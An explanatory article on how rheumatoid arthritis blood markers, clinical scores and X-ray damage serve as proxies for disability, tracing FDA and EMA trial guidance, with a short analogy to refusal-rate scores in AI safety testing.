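# Blood markers, joint damage and AI safety scores: how to tell whether a proxy measure predicts harm

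## Rheumatoid arthritis, its drugs and its measures

Rheumatoid arthritis is a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, mainly the small ones. It affects between 0.5% and 1% of people in Europe and North America. For decades researchers judged new drugs for it largely by signs of inflammation, including two cheap blood tests. Rheumatologists later asked for X-ray evidence that a drug slowed joint destruction, which takes longer to collect. They asked because a drug can improve a measurement without equally improving the outcome that the measurement is supposed to predict. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety face a similar problem, because they have test scores but want to know about harm in the world.

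### What happens in the joint

A thin membrane called the synovium lines a healthy joint. In rheumatoid arthritis, immune cells move into this membrane and inflame it. Some of them release cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to act on other cells. The three that matter most here are tumour necrosis factor (TNF), interleukin-1 and interleukin-6. The review *Comprehensive Profiling of Cytokines and Growth Factors* reports that they promote the formation of bone-dissolving cells and activate cells in the synovium that secrete cartilage-degrading enzymes. The membrane thickens into an invasive tissue, the pannus, which destroys the cartilage and bone next to it.

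The lost bone shows up on an X-ray as small notches in the joint's edge, called erosions. Cartilage is invisible on X-rays, so its thinning appears as a narrower gap between the bones. Rheumatologists add up both kinds of damage in the modified Sharp score. The damage is permanent, and over years the joints deform and the patient finds it harder to grip, reach and walk.

*Early biomarkers of joint damage in rheumatoid and psoriatic arthritis* (Mc Ardle, Flatley and colleagues, 2015) gives reasons to doubt that the disease simply progresses from inflammation to joint damage to disability. Bone loss can begin before any joint is visibly inflamed. In one imaging study the paper describes, healthy people who carried an antibody typical of the disease already had altered bone, while people without the antibody did not. Inflammation of the synovium may therefore not be the only cause of damage.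 Pain and swelling can also disable people whose joints are still intact, and some patients never develop the destructive form of the disease. So even a perfect measure of inflammation would capture only part of what determines a patient's future.

### Two blood tests

The erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) is the number of millimetres that red blood cells sink in an hour when blood stands in an upright tube. It measures inflammation indirectly. Inflammation raises the blood's level of fibrinogen, a clotting protein that makes red cells stack like coins, and the stacks sink faster than single cells. The ESR also depends on the patient's age and sex and on the share of red cells in the blood, and it stays high long after inflammation has ended.

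C-reactive protein (CRP) is a single substance whose concentration a laboratory measures directly. The liver makes most of it. *CRP (C-Reactive Protein) Revisited* (Nagasawa, 2026) traces its discovery to 1930, when two researchers found it in the blood of patients with pneumonia. CRP sticks to bacteria and damaged cells and helps the immune system clear them. Interleukin-6 travels from the site of an infection or injury to the liver and switches on the CRP gene, and interleukin-1 strengthens the effect. An inflamed joint releases the same cytokines as an infected lung, so the liver responds in the same way. CRP has a half-life of about 19 hours, so its level falls within days once the liver stops making more.

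CRP production in the liver depends on interleukin-6, so a drug that blocks interleukin-6 reduces that production whatever happens in the joint. The review *Pentraxins* notes that CRP levels fell dramatically in trials of an antibody against the interleukin-6 receptor.

ESR and CRP are acute-phase markers, blood measures that rise with inflammation. Neither is specific to rheumatoid arthritis. Infections and cancers raise both, and smoking, obesity, blood pressure and genetic variation affect a person's normal CRP. *Real-World Distributions and Concordance of C-Reactive Protein and Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate* (Popescu, Enache and colleagues, 2026) compared 44,427 pairs of same-day results from a rheumatology hospital in Bucharest. In 27% of the pairs, one marker was high and the other normal. CRP was high in only half of the measurements from patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and it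 was high more often in gout.

About 40% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis have a normal ESR and CRP, according to Colina and Campana (2025) in *Precision Medicine in Rheumatology*. However, an earlier abstract, *An evidence-based approach to laboratory tests in usual care* (2014), gives "more than 40%" for patients with a normal ESR *or* a normal CRP when they first see a doctor, which is a weaker condition than having both normal. *Initial presentation of early rheumatoid arthritis* (Weman, Salo and colleagues, 2023) found a normal CRP in 53% and a normal ESR in 60% of 1,816 newly diagnosed patients in Finland, so anywhere from 13% to 53% could have had both normal.

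*Clinical disease activity and acute phase reactant levels are discordant* (Kay, Morgacheva and colleagues, 2014) found that 58% of 9,135 people with active disease in a US registry had neither marker raised. Many were already taking effective drugs, which lower the markers, but the share was still 54% among those who had never taken a biologic drug. So 40% is a reasonable round figure for this share, and possibly a low one. The exact share depends on the cut-off and on which patients are already being treated.

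According to the same paper, trials of new drugs typically admit only patients with raised ESR or CRP. Much of the trial evidence on these markers therefore leaves out the many patients who have active disease but normal blood tests.

### The drugs

Rheumatologists use five broad groups of drugs. Those that change the course of the disease, rather than only easing its symptoms, are called disease-modifying antirheumatic drugs (DMARDs).

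- Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, relieve pain and stiffness but do not slow the disease.
- Glucocorticoids, such as prednisone, suppress inflammation quickly. Doctors in Europe mostly use them for a short time, while a slower drug takes effect.
- The older DMARDs include gold salts, once a standard treatment, as well as sulfasalazine and methotrexate. US approval of low-dose methotrexate for this disease came in 1988.
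- Biologics are large proteins, many of them antibodies, that act on one chosen molecule or type of cell. Adalimumab and infliximab block TNF; tocilizumab and sarilumab block the interleukin-6 receptor.
- Janus kinase (JAK) inhibitors, such as tofacitinib, are small molecules that interrupt signals inside cells. One of the signals they interrupt is the one interleukin-6 sends.

The current European guidance, *EULAR recommendations for the management of rheumatoid arthritis* (Smolen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), advises starting patients on methotrexate, ideally with a short course of glucocorticoids. If that does not work well enough within three to six months, the doctor adds a biologic. A JAK inhibitor is an alternative, but only after the doctor has weighed the patient's risk of heart attacks, cancers and blood clots. Across groups of patients, biologics and JAK inhibitors work about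 equally well, but their effects on the blood tests differ.

### Three scores from the clinic

No single sign measures the disease adequately, so trials combine several. *Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2013), a draft guidance for drug developers from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines the three most common scores.

ACR20, named after the American College of Rheumatology, is a yes-or-no measure. A patient counts as a responder if the numbers of tender and swollen joints both fall by at least 20% and at least three of five other measures also improve by at least 20%. The five are the patient's pain, the patient's overall rating of the disease, the doctor's overall rating, physical function, and a blood test for an acute-phase marker. A patient can qualify without any change in the blood test, but if only two of the other four measures have improved enough, the result depends on it.

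DAS28 is a continuous score built from 28 joints, an acute-phase marker and the patient's own rating. The version that uses the ESR is:

DAS28 = 0.56 × √(tender joints) + 0.28 × √(swollen joints) + 0.70 × ln(ESR) + 0.014 × (patient's rating, 0 to 100)

The blood test always counts towards DAS28, and it can change the score considerably. If a patient's ESR falls from 60 to 10 while the joints and the patient's rating stay the same, the score drops by 0.70 × ln(6), or about 1.25 points. The median score at diagnosis in the Finnish data was 3.9, and the FDA mentions a score below 2.6 as a sign of low disease activity, so a change in the blood test alone could cover nearly all of that 1.3-point difference. Smolen and colleagues discourage the use of DAS28 to define remission partly because drugs that interfere with interleukin-6 lower the blood marker even in patients who are no better.

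For the HAQ-DI, the disability index of the Health Assessment Questionnaire, patients answer 20 questions about how much difficulty they had over the past week with activities such as dressing, eating, walking and gripping. The score, which includes no blood test, runs from 0 to 3, and a value below 0.5 indicates good function.

### Biomarkers, surrogates and outcomes

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines the terms that US regulators and researchers share for sorting such measures. A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment, and by definition it does not measure a clinical outcome.

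A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a trial in place of a clinical outcome they expect it to predict. The working group grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A validated surrogate has strong evidence that an *effect* on it predicts a specific clinical benefit, and it is validated only for a defined context.

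A surrogate must meet a much stricter standard than a prognostic biomarker, which only has to predict which patients are likely to do badly. CRP could predict this well and still fail as a surrogate if drugs that lower it do not reliably protect joints.

An intermediate clinical endpoint is a real clinical outcome that researchers can measure before irreversible harm or death occurs and that probably predicts a drug's effect on those later events. The working group's example is exercise tolerance in heart failure. An improved HAQ-DI score after three months could be a similar endpoint in arthritis, because the patient already functions better and may be less likely to become permanently disabled.

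| Measure | What it records | Acute-phase marker included? | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR and CRP | Inflammation, from blood | Each is one | Biomarker |
| Modified Sharp score | Erosions and narrowed joint spaces on X-rays | No | Biomarker |
| ACR20 | Improvement in joints and in three of five other measures | Yes, as one of the five | Mixture |
| DAS28 | Current disease activity | Yes, always | Mixture |
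| HAQ-DI | Difficulty with daily activities | No | Clinical outcome |

Joint damage on an X-ray, in the second row, is also a proxy, though it is closer to the harm patients experience than the blood tests rheumatologists relied on earlier. Patients do not feel an erosion as such, and the working group counts radiographic characteristics among biomarkers. The FDA likewise describes slower damage on X-rays as a predictor of less disability later.

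### Safety scores for AI systems

An AI safety evaluation is a test in which people give an AI system inputs or tasks and grade its behaviour for signs of danger. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and others measure what it tends to do.

The refusal rate on harmful requests is a simple example of the second kind. Testers write, say, 500 requests that a chatbot should turn down, such as requests for help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. They give the chatbot each request, and a person or another AI model marks each reply as a refusal or as help. If the chatbot refuses 480 times, its refusal rate is 96%.

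That number describes 500 replies to 500 prompts, judged by one grader's rules. A developer, regulator or journalist who concludes that a system with a rate of 96% is safer to release than one with 90% is using the rate as a proxy score, a safety score that stands for harm in the world. This conclusion assumes that people who mean harm would ask in roughly the way the testers did, that a refusal would stop them even though they could rephrase the request or turn to another system, and that the replies marked as help would be accurate and useful enough to make a difference.

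In the terms of the BEST glossary, the refusal rate is closer to CRP than to HAQ-DI, because it is a property of the system and does not record what happened to any person. The glossary also distinguishes analytical validation, which establishes that a test measures accurately and precisely, from clinical validation, which establishes that it identifies or predicts what it is meant to. The two are easy to confuse when the subject is AI. Testers can do much of the analytical validation of a refusal rate in an afternoon, by running the 500 prompts again and having a second grader mark the replies, but they need data on harm for clinical validation.

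## How far regulators moved from inflammation to X-ray evidence

Doctors saw joints deteriorate in arthritis patients whose blood tests, such as the ESR and CRP, had improved, and in 1999 the FDA set out a separate label claim for drugs that slow joint damage. The FDA did not replace a blood-test requirement with an X-ray requirement, however. Its 1988 standard contained no blood test, and under the 1999 guidance a company could still win approval without X-rays. When X-ray trials later became harder to run, regulators in the United States and Europe made allowances for that.

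### The evidence for the blood tests

Rheumatologists who trusted the markers had both biological and clinical evidence. Amos, Constable and colleagues (1977), in *Rheumatoid arthritis*, measured CRP and ESR in 56 patients and counted the erosions on their X-rays. Damage was significantly more likely where CRP and ESR stayed high. Later researchers mostly agreed that higher levels went with more damage, but they disagreed about which test was better. According to Kay and colleagues, some studies tied a raised ESR to erosions, while in others a CRP above 20 mg/L was the better guide to damage.

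CRP is also somewhat related to joint replacement. In *The association between C-reactive protein and the likelihood of progression*, Poole, Conway and colleagues (2008) followed 2,421 people with rheumatoid arthritis through British general practice records. Of these, 125 had major joint surgery, nearly always a hip or knee replacement. The researchers averaged each patient's CRP results over the whole period and adjusted for age and body mass index. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of mean CRP was associated with a 36% higher rate of surgery (95% confidence interval 10% to 67%), so a patient whose mean CRP was twice another's had a rate about 24% higher.

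A drug developer would want to know whether the risk falls when CRP falls, but the data were limited. About 1,300 patients had CRP results roughly a year apart, and only 54 of them went on to surgery. Poole and colleagues sorted these patients by whether each result was above 10 mg/L.

| CRP at the start, then a year later | Rate of joint replacement, relative to low–low | 95% confidence interval |
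|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 1 | – |
| Low, high | 1.86 | 0.69 to 5.01 |
| High, low | 1.46 | 0.56 to 3.78 |
| High, high | 2.19 | 1.04 to 4.64 |

The excess risk was 46% in patients whose CRP fell and 119% in patients whose CRP stayed high, as one would expect if lowering CRP protected joints. But the intervals are so wide that the data also fit no protection at all. Poole and colleagues went beyond their data in suggesting that the risk is modifiable and that CRP could serve as a surrogate when economists compare DMARDs. They also did not adjust for the drugs patients were taking. All four authors either worked for Wyeth, which then sold the TNF blocker etanercept in Europe, or received funding from it.

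CRP also correlates fairly weakly with X-ray damage. In *Acute phase reactants add little to composite disease activity indices* (2005), Aletaha, Nell and colleagues followed 56 patients for three years. They compared the change in the patients' X-ray scores on the Larsen scale, an alternative to the modified Sharp score, with several measures averaged over that time. The correlation was 0.28 with CRP alone and 0.58 with DAS28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.54 with the Clinical Disease Activity Index (CDAI), which adds up joint counts and the patient's and doctor's ratings without a blood test.

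Squaring the correlations shows that CRP statistically accounted for about 8% of the variation in joint damage and the CDAI for about 29%. The true figures could be quite different, since the confidence interval for CRP's correlation ran from 0.02 to 0.51. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that DAS28's predictive value came mainly from the blood test.

### Joints that worsened while the blood tests improved

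Kay and colleagues warn that in patients on non-biologic DMARDs, joints may keep eroding and function may decline even though the ESR stays low and clinical signs improve. One of the two studies they cite for this is the 1977 paper by Amos and colleagues. The same small group of patients thus supplied evidence for two compatible claims, that damage is more likely when the markers stay high and that it can still occur in some patients whose markers have fallen. Mc Ardle and colleagues add that some patients whose disease may progress have a normal CRP and ESR throughout.

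A patient's ESR can fall while the X-ray score keeps rising, even if the drug is protecting the joints. The ESR reflects recent inflammation, whereas an X-ray shows all the damage since the disease began. Suppose a drug halves a patient's inflammation and erosions then form at half the former rate. The X-ray score still rises, although the drug has prevented half of the new damage. A doctor who looks only at this patient's X-rays could wrongly conclude that the drug had failed. To find out whether a drug protects joints, researchers have to compare X-rays from treated patients with X-rays from similar patients who did not get the drug.

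Some researchers were already using X-rays in drug trials at the time. *Comparison of Azathioprine, Cyclophosphamide, and Gold in Treatment of Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Currey, Harris and colleagues, 1974) reports an 18-month double-blind trial in patients with relatively early disease. Azathioprine and cyclophosphamide, which suppress the immune system, relieved the disease about as well as gold. They also let doctors reduce steroid doses and slowed deterioration on X-rays. Researchers were therefore judging drugs by their effect on the joint at least 25 years before the FDA's structural claim. Because the trial compared three active drugs with one another, it could not measure how far joints would have deteriorated without any of them.

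In 1983, nine years later, it was still an open question whether any drug therapy slowed the joint deterioration seen on X-rays in rheumatoid arthritis, although doctors had been prescribing gold for decades. Iannuzzi and colleagues reviewed the question that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### What counted as success in 1988

The FDA first issued advice to developers of arthritis drugs in September 1977 and revised it in April 1988 as *Guidelines for the clinical evaluation of anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic drugs*. The agency recommended four measures in the revision and listed them again in *Clinical Development Programs for Drugs, Devices, and Biological Products* (1999): a count of painful or tender joints, a count of swollen joints, the doctor's overall rating and the patient's overall rating. By convention, a trial succeeded if the treated group improved significantly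 more than the control group on at least three of the four.

Neither the ESR nor CRP is on that list. A drug that lowered both markers sharply and did nothing else would have failed.

The markers had influence in other ways, including through the entry rules of many trials. The ESR was also one of six criteria for remission that American rheumatologists published in 1981. It had to be below 20 for men or 30 for women. The other criteria were morning stiffness of less than 15 minutes, no fatigue, no joint pain, no tenderness and no swelling. A patient had to meet at least five of the six, so one with a raised ESR could still qualify.

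In the 1990s the blood test formally became part of the core set of seven measures behind ACR20. By 1999 the FDA accepted ACR20 and the core set as alternatives to its own four measures. Between 1988 and 1999, the FDA therefore added a blood test to its standard for symptoms at about the same time as it added X-rays to its standards for other benefits, rather than replacing blood tests with X-rays.

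### The six claims of 1999

The February 1999 guidance set out six claims a company could make on a drug's label, each requiring its own evidence. Before that, the FDA allowed a narrower range of claims, and most arthritis drugs on the market were labeled for relief of symptoms.

| Claim | What the trials had to show | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in signs and symptoms | Improvement by ACR20, a similar composite, or an accepted set of measures such as the older four | 6 months, or 3 for well-understood classes such as NSAIDs |
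| Major clinical response | More patients with ACR70 (the same as ACR20, but with 70% improvement) for six months without a break | At least 7 months |
| Complete clinical response | Remission and no X-ray progression for six months, on treatment | 1 year for all but the fastest drugs |
| Remission | The same result, off all antirheumatic drugs | Ordinarily at least 1 year |
| Prevention of disability | A benefit on the HAQ or a comparable questionnaire | 2 to 5 years |
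| Prevention of structural damage | Slower X-ray progression, or no new erosions | At least 1 year |

Three of the six claims involve X-rays, but the FDA expected most drugs to start with a claim that doesn't, which is that the drug reduces signs and symptoms. A company could therefore bring a drug to market on six months of symptom data and seek the structural claim later, if at all. The FDA offered an additional claim for better evidence but did not make that evidence a condition for approval.

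The FDA required companies that wanted the structural claim to compare X-rays taken at the start of the trial with X-rays taken after one year, using the modified Sharp score, the Larsen scale or another validated index. The comparison had to include every patient assigned to a treatment, even those who had stopped taking it, and patients who left the trial had to have X-rays when they left. People often abandon a drug that is not working, so if the analysis left them out, a drug that failed half of its users could look as good as one that helped everybody.

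The FDA also considered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can detect smaller changes than X-rays can. It saw this sensitivity as both an advantage and a difficulty, because a trial might find a statistically significant difference that was too small to matter. Researchers first had to establish how large a difference on MRI corresponds to a real benefit.

The agency was just as careful about X-rays. It expected a company seeking the structural claim to earn one of the other claims too, because "slowing of radiographic progression does not in itself define a patient benefit". It called slower progression a surrogate marker for the patient's overall benefit. It foresaw one exception, a drug that protects joints without acting on acute inflammation. Slower damage on X-rays might be the first sign that such a drug was useful, and the drug might qualify for accelerated approval on condition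 that the company later demonstrated a clinical benefit.

So the FDA still treated X-ray damage as a proxy, though one closer to disability than the blood test, which it kept. The claims for complete response and remission required both the 1981 criteria, which include a limit on the ESR, and X-rays showing that joint damage had stopped.

### The first structural claims

Leflunomide appears to have been the first rheumatoid arthritis drug approved with a claim that it slows joint damage. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *FDA approval of arava leflunomide for rheumatoid arthritis treatment* (2005) describes it as the first new disease-modifying antirheumatic drug since methotrexate in the late 1980s. Its approved indication, reproduced in Relias Media's *Leflunomide (Arava)*, covered relief of signs and symptoms as well as slower structural damage, judged by erosions and narrowed joint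 spaces on X-rays.

The FDA granted this on 10 September 1998, five months before it issued the final guidance. The agency had evidently been working on the new claims for some time by then, since its docket number for the guidance dates from 1996. It soon granted structural claims to the TNF blockers etanercept and infliximab as well, basing infliximab's on a trial called ATTRACT.

A claim that a drug slows structural damage covers only the joints, not harm to other organs such as the liver. In December 2001 the US consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills advised its readers not to use leflunomide at all. Its article *Europeans Strengthen Liver Toxicity Warnings on the Arthritis Drug Leflunomide (ARAVA)* (2001) said that the drug's potential to harm the liver was known before its approval.

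### Why the X-ray trials became harder

To demonstrate that a drug slows damage, researchers need a control group whose joints deteriorate. Better treatment has made such groups scarce.

Part of the reason is ethical. Once effective drugs existed and doctors had learned to use them early, it was no longer acceptable to leave people with active disease on a placebo while they lost bone that would not grow back. Older trials of joint damage had usually kept a placebo group for six months or longer. In its 2013 draft guidance, the FDA said this was no longer feasible. It wanted any trial longer than 12 weeks to include either an active drug as the comparison or a way for patients with active disease to switch to rescue treatment. In its *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products* (2017), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) limits placebo to 6 to 12 weeks for patients who have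 never taken a DMARD, and prefers no more than three months for those in whom a DMARD has not worked well enough.

The patients in trials have changed too. Classification criteria from 2010 let investigators enrol people before any erosion has appeared. Patients on placebo often keep taking methotrexate, so the control group is partly treated. Damage also develops slowly, and in only a fraction of the people enrolled. As a result, the control group barely worsens during the trial, which leaves little damage for a new drug to prevent.

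Some arithmetic gives an idea of the cost. For a trial with the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference between the groups)²

In an invented example, the standard deviation of the change in Sharp score is 8 points, the control group worsens by 4 points during the trial, and the new drug stops progression completely. The trial then needs about 64 patients per group to detect the 4-point difference. If the control group worsens by only 1 point, the difference is at most 1 point, and the trial needs about 1,024 patients per group. In practice the increase would be smaller than sixteenfold, because the standard deviation would probably shrink too as more patients showed no change at all. A shorter trial has the same effect as a healthier control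 group, because joints that deteriorate steadily by 4 points a year deteriorate by only about 0.9 points in 12 weeks.

Giving the comparison group an active drug solves the ethical problem but makes the statistical one worse, because both groups then have some protection. The FDA suggested that companies look for ways around this, such as counting the patients who show any progression instead of averaging the scores. It thought that MRI and ultrasound might reveal a benefit in shorter trials, but it still did not regard either technique as validated for this purpose 14 years after it first asked what a change on MRI means for patients. The EMA held much the same view in 2017 and added that imaging is difficult to standardise across centres.

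### The partial retreat

The FDA's 2013 draft bases approval on clinical response and physical function. A company can demonstrate clinical response with ACR20 and physical function with the HAQ-DI, and 12-week placebo-controlled trials are generally sufficient for both. The FDA places structural damage under "other domains", together with remission, and treats evidence on it as a way to characterise a drug further.

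Companies did not need X-rays for a first approval under the 1999 guidance either, but X-ray evidence has since lost standing. It went from one of six named claims, with a possible route to approval of its own, to supplementary information. Over the same period, physical function became central. In 1999 a company needed a trial of two to five years to make any claim about disability, whereas the 2013 draft makes function a core requirement and accepts results after 12 weeks. From those results doctors can learn that patients can do more now, but not whether the same patients will be less disabled in ten years, which the long trials with X-rays were an attempt to find out.

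In its guideline, adopted in December 2017 and in force since July 2018, the EMA prefers remission after three to six months as the main result of a trial. It accepts low disease activity instead for patients whose earlier drugs have failed. Companies may measure either one with DAS28, the CDAI or a related index. X-ray damage and the HAQ-DI are secondary results, and CRP on its own is only a supportive one. The EMA does not require companies to formally demonstrate that a drug prevents structural damage before it is approved.

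The EMA justifies this with long-term studies of patients on DMARDs, in which larger and longer-lasting falls in disease activity scores were associated with less progression on X-rays. It concludes that remission or low disease activity could serve as an indirect indicator that a drug protects joints. It is thus willing to use a clinical score as a proxy for the X-ray, which is itself a proxy for disability. Most of the scores it accepts include an acute-phase marker. The EMA notes that the CDAI is the only score that does not depend on CRP or ESR, and recommends it as one possible check on the main result.

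The EMA is concerned that "silent" inflammation, too slight to affect the scores, could go on destroying joints in patients who count as being in remission. It therefore expects companies to X-ray patients' hands, and possibly their feet, in at least one of the main long-term trials. The people who read the X-rays must not know which treatment a patient received. Companies have to report erosions and joint-space narrowing separately and as a total, along with how many patients showed no progression.

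These X-rays are meant as reassurance that damage does not get worse during treatment, for example compared with a drug already known to protect joints. They would probably show if a drug let joints deteriorate quickly, but they are a weaker test of a drug that protects joints only a little. If hardly anyone in either group was going to develop erosions within a year, the two groups will look alike whether or not the new drug works.

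Neither agency appears to have replaced these texts. The FDA intended its 2013 draft, once final, to replace the 1999 guidance, but in April 2026 its website still listed the 1999 guidance as final. The six claims therefore remained official US advice 27 years after the FDA wrote them, and the agency's explanation of why one of them had become so hard to prove was still a draft. The EMA was still publishing the 2017 version of its guideline in June 2024.

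## Choosing the outcome and measuring it

Before researchers can test whether a blood marker such as CRP predicts joint damage, they need a reliable measure of the damage. If two people disagree about what an X-ray shows, a weak correlation between CRP and damage could mean either that CRP is a poor predictor or that the damage was measured poorly. Rheumatologists have largely solved this measurement problem for groups of patients, but not for single patients. Researchers also have to ask whether joint damage is the right outcome, because it explains less of patients' disability than one might expect.

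### How readers score an X-ray

Most large trials use rheumatologist Désirée van der Heijde's version of the modified Sharp score, in which a trained reader grades erosions and narrowed joint spaces separately. *Relationship between time-integrated disease activity estimated by DAS28-CRP and radiographic progression* gives the number of joints and the highest grade for each.

| | Joints in hands and wrists | Highest grade | Joints in feet | Highest grade | Maximum total |
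|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosions | 32 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 280 |
| Joint-space narrowing | 30 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 168 |

The two totals add up to a maximum of 448. *Assessing structural damage progression in psoriatic arthritis* explains the grades for a version adapted to a related disease. Larger erosions get higher grades, and a 3 means the erosion extends past the middle of the joint. If a joint has several erosions, their grades are added together, up to the limit. A foot joint can score 10 because each of its two sides can score 5. For narrowing, 0 means a normal gap, and 4 means the gap has disappeared and the bones have fused or slipped out of line.

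Because the score is a sum, patients with very different hand damage can get the same total. Twenty points could mean one small erosion in each of 20 joints, or four destroyed finger joints. The patient with the destroyed joints would probably have more trouble opening a jar or turning a key.

### Readers, reading order and the smallest detectable change

In a typical trial, two readers score every film independently, without knowing which treatment the patient received, and the analysts average their scores. If the two scores are far apart, a third reader usually scores the film too. The readers see all of one patient's films in a single session but normally do not know the order in which they were taken, because a reader who knows which film is the latest may expect to find more damage on it.

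Scores are less precise when readers don't know the order in which the films were taken. In *Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency*, two readers repeatedly scored films of 62 patients taken over 11 years. When the readers knew the order, they found 0.4 points more progression per year, and the standard error of the progression rate fell from 0.35 to 0.30. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the square of that error, so a trial that showed readers the order would need about 27% fewer patients.

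The paper concludes that reading in order does not cause bias. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows the true amount of damage. The extra 0.4 points could be real changes that readers otherwise hesitate to score, or could come from the readers' expectations. But such an error should affect both groups in a trial about equally, as long as the readers do not know who got which drug.

Even experts find it hard to guess which of two films of a joint was taken first. *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs* reports that experts agreed on which film looked better or worse in 77% of cases, but on the correct order in only 58%. Some patients' scores fall over time, either because of reading error or because a little bone has grown back.

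To judge whether a single patient has really got worse, researchers use the smallest detectable change. This is the change in score that exceeds what disagreement between readers would normally produce. When a trial averages two readers, it is

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × SD ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.98 × SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the difference between the two readers' estimates of change. If that is 3 points, only a change of about 2.9 points or more counts as real.

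Across 15 trials of biologic drugs, with 7,643 patients, the smallest detectable change averaged 3.0 points and the median progression was 1.1 points. So the average change in a typical trial was about a third of what readers could reliably detect in one person. The trials could still find differences between drugs, because random reading errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of patients. But a doctor who sees a patient's score rise by one point cannot tell from this that the treatment is failing.

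### When a few patients decide the result

In most trials the majority of patients barely change and a few deteriorate quickly. In the following invented trial, each group has 100 patients.

| Change in Sharp score over a year | Control group | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80 patients | 80 patients |
| 2 points | 17 patients | 20 patients |
| 22 points | 3 patients | 0 patients |
| Mean change | 1.0 | 0.4 |

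The drug appears to cut mean progression by 60%, but the whole difference comes from the three highest scores in each group. Without them, both means are 0.35. The median change is zero in both groups, and 20% of patients in each group got worse. Perhaps the drug prevents rapid joint destruction, which would be its most valuable effect. But if it did nothing and three of the 200 patients were going to deteriorate quickly anyway, all three would end up in the control group about one time in eight.

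A few extreme patients can determine whether a trial's result is statistically significant. *Is radiographic progression in modern rheumatoid arthritis trials still a robust outcome?* (Landewé, Connell and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed a trial of the JAK inhibitor tofacitinib in patients who were also taking methotrexate. At six months, the lower dose's effect on joint damage had narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). It became significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 1% of patients from each end of each group, which meant about three patients at each end of the low-dose group of 277.

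The reanalysis came after the trial, and several of the researchers worked for Pfizer, which makes tofacitinib. The reanalysis is better evidence that the original result was fragile than that the lower dose works. Trimming also discards the patients with the fastest damage, who have the most to gain from treatment, and in the invented trial it would remove all of the drug's apparent benefit.

Some patients leave a trial or switch to another treatment before their final X-ray, so analysts have to estimate the missing score. They can carry the last recorded score forward, which assumes no further damage, or extend the patient's earlier trend in a straight line. If a patient gains 1 point in the first 12 weeks of a 44-week trial and then leaves, the first method gives a total change of 1 point and the second gives 3.7.

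In *Robust analyses for radiographic progression in rheumatoid arthritis*, Landewé, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared such methods on simulated trials. Carrying the last score forward gave clearly biased results when the drug worked. Straight-line extension did well if damage built up steadily, but every method had a large bias if damage started slowly and then sped up. The researchers preferred a statistical model that estimates each patient's rate of damage from all available films.

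They also tried the methods on a real trial of the JAK inhibitor baricitinib. The drug's advantage over placebo at 24 weeks was 0.45 points with the last score carried forward and 0.49 with extension. With the preferred model, it was between 0.49 and 0.62, depending on how the analysts entered the dates. Baricitinib was better than placebo in every analysis, but the largest estimate was more than a third higher than the smallest.

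### How much disability comes from damage

The FDA accepted slower X-ray damage only as a surrogate, so we need to know how much disability comes with a given amount of damage. Van der Heijde, Landewé and colleagues (2008) examined this in *Level of radiographic damage and radiographic progression are determinants of physical function*, using data from 622 patients who took etanercept, methotrexate or both for two years. After adjustment for age, sex, disease activity and other factors, each additional Sharp point was associated with a HAQ-DI score 0.0019 higher (95% confidence interval 0.0011 to 0.0027). Each additional point on the Disease Activity Score, the forerunner of DAS28, was associated with a score 0.255 higher, about the same difference as for 134 Sharp points.

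At the start of that trial, the average patient had a Sharp score of 33 and a HAQ-DI of 1.72 out of 3. By this estimate, damage accounted for only about 0.06 of the 1.72. Some researchers instead subtract the effect of current inflammation and attribute the remaining disability to damage. They get about 0.01 HAQ-DI points per Sharp point, which would make damage responsible for 0.33 of the 1.72, or about a fifth. Their method could overstate the effect of damage, because the remaining disability also includes the effects of old age and other illnesses.

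Other estimates are similar. Van der Heijde and colleagues cite a review in which damage accounted for 25% of disability, and an analysis in which the irreversible share of the HAQ-DI score ranged from 0% to 33% and increased with disease duration.

In the first years of rheumatoid arthritis, joint damage is only weakly linked to disability. Eberhard, Rydell and colleagues (2023), in *Radiographic damage in early rheumatoid arthritis is associated with increased disability*, followed 233 newly diagnosed patients in Malmö, Sweden, for five years. More erosions were associated with more disability, but no X-ray score was related to pain. At five years, each tender joint was associated with a HAQ-DI disability score 0.037 higher and each erosion point with a score 0.009 higher, so one tender joint was associated with about as much disability as four erosion points. Tender joints, erosions, age,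 sex and a blood marker together accounted for only 28% of the variation in disability.

In another cohort with early disease, *Prognostic factors of 10-year radiographic outcome in early rheumatoid arthritis* found no significant correlation between the total Sharp score and the HAQ-DI at the start or after three, five or ten years, although disease activity correlated with disability at every visit. *Baseline patient reported outcomes are more consistent predictors of long-term functional disability*, a review of 37 studies, found that erosions at diagnosis generally predicted later disability weakly or not at all, while the patient's first HAQ-DI score predicted it consistently.

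The link between joint damage and disability grows stronger as damage accumulates. Among patients followed for 12 years, the correlation between damage (Sharp score) and disability (HAQ-DI) rose from 0.22 at the start to 0.57 at the end, so damage accounted for about 5% of the variation in disability at first and about 32% by the end. Researchers disagree about which kind of damage matters more. Eberhard and colleagues found a more consistent link with erosions than with narrowed joint spaces. In *Structural and Functional Outcomes in Rheumatoid Arthritis After 10-Year Therapy*, narrowed joint spaces at the start were strongly associated with disability ten years later, but erosions were not.

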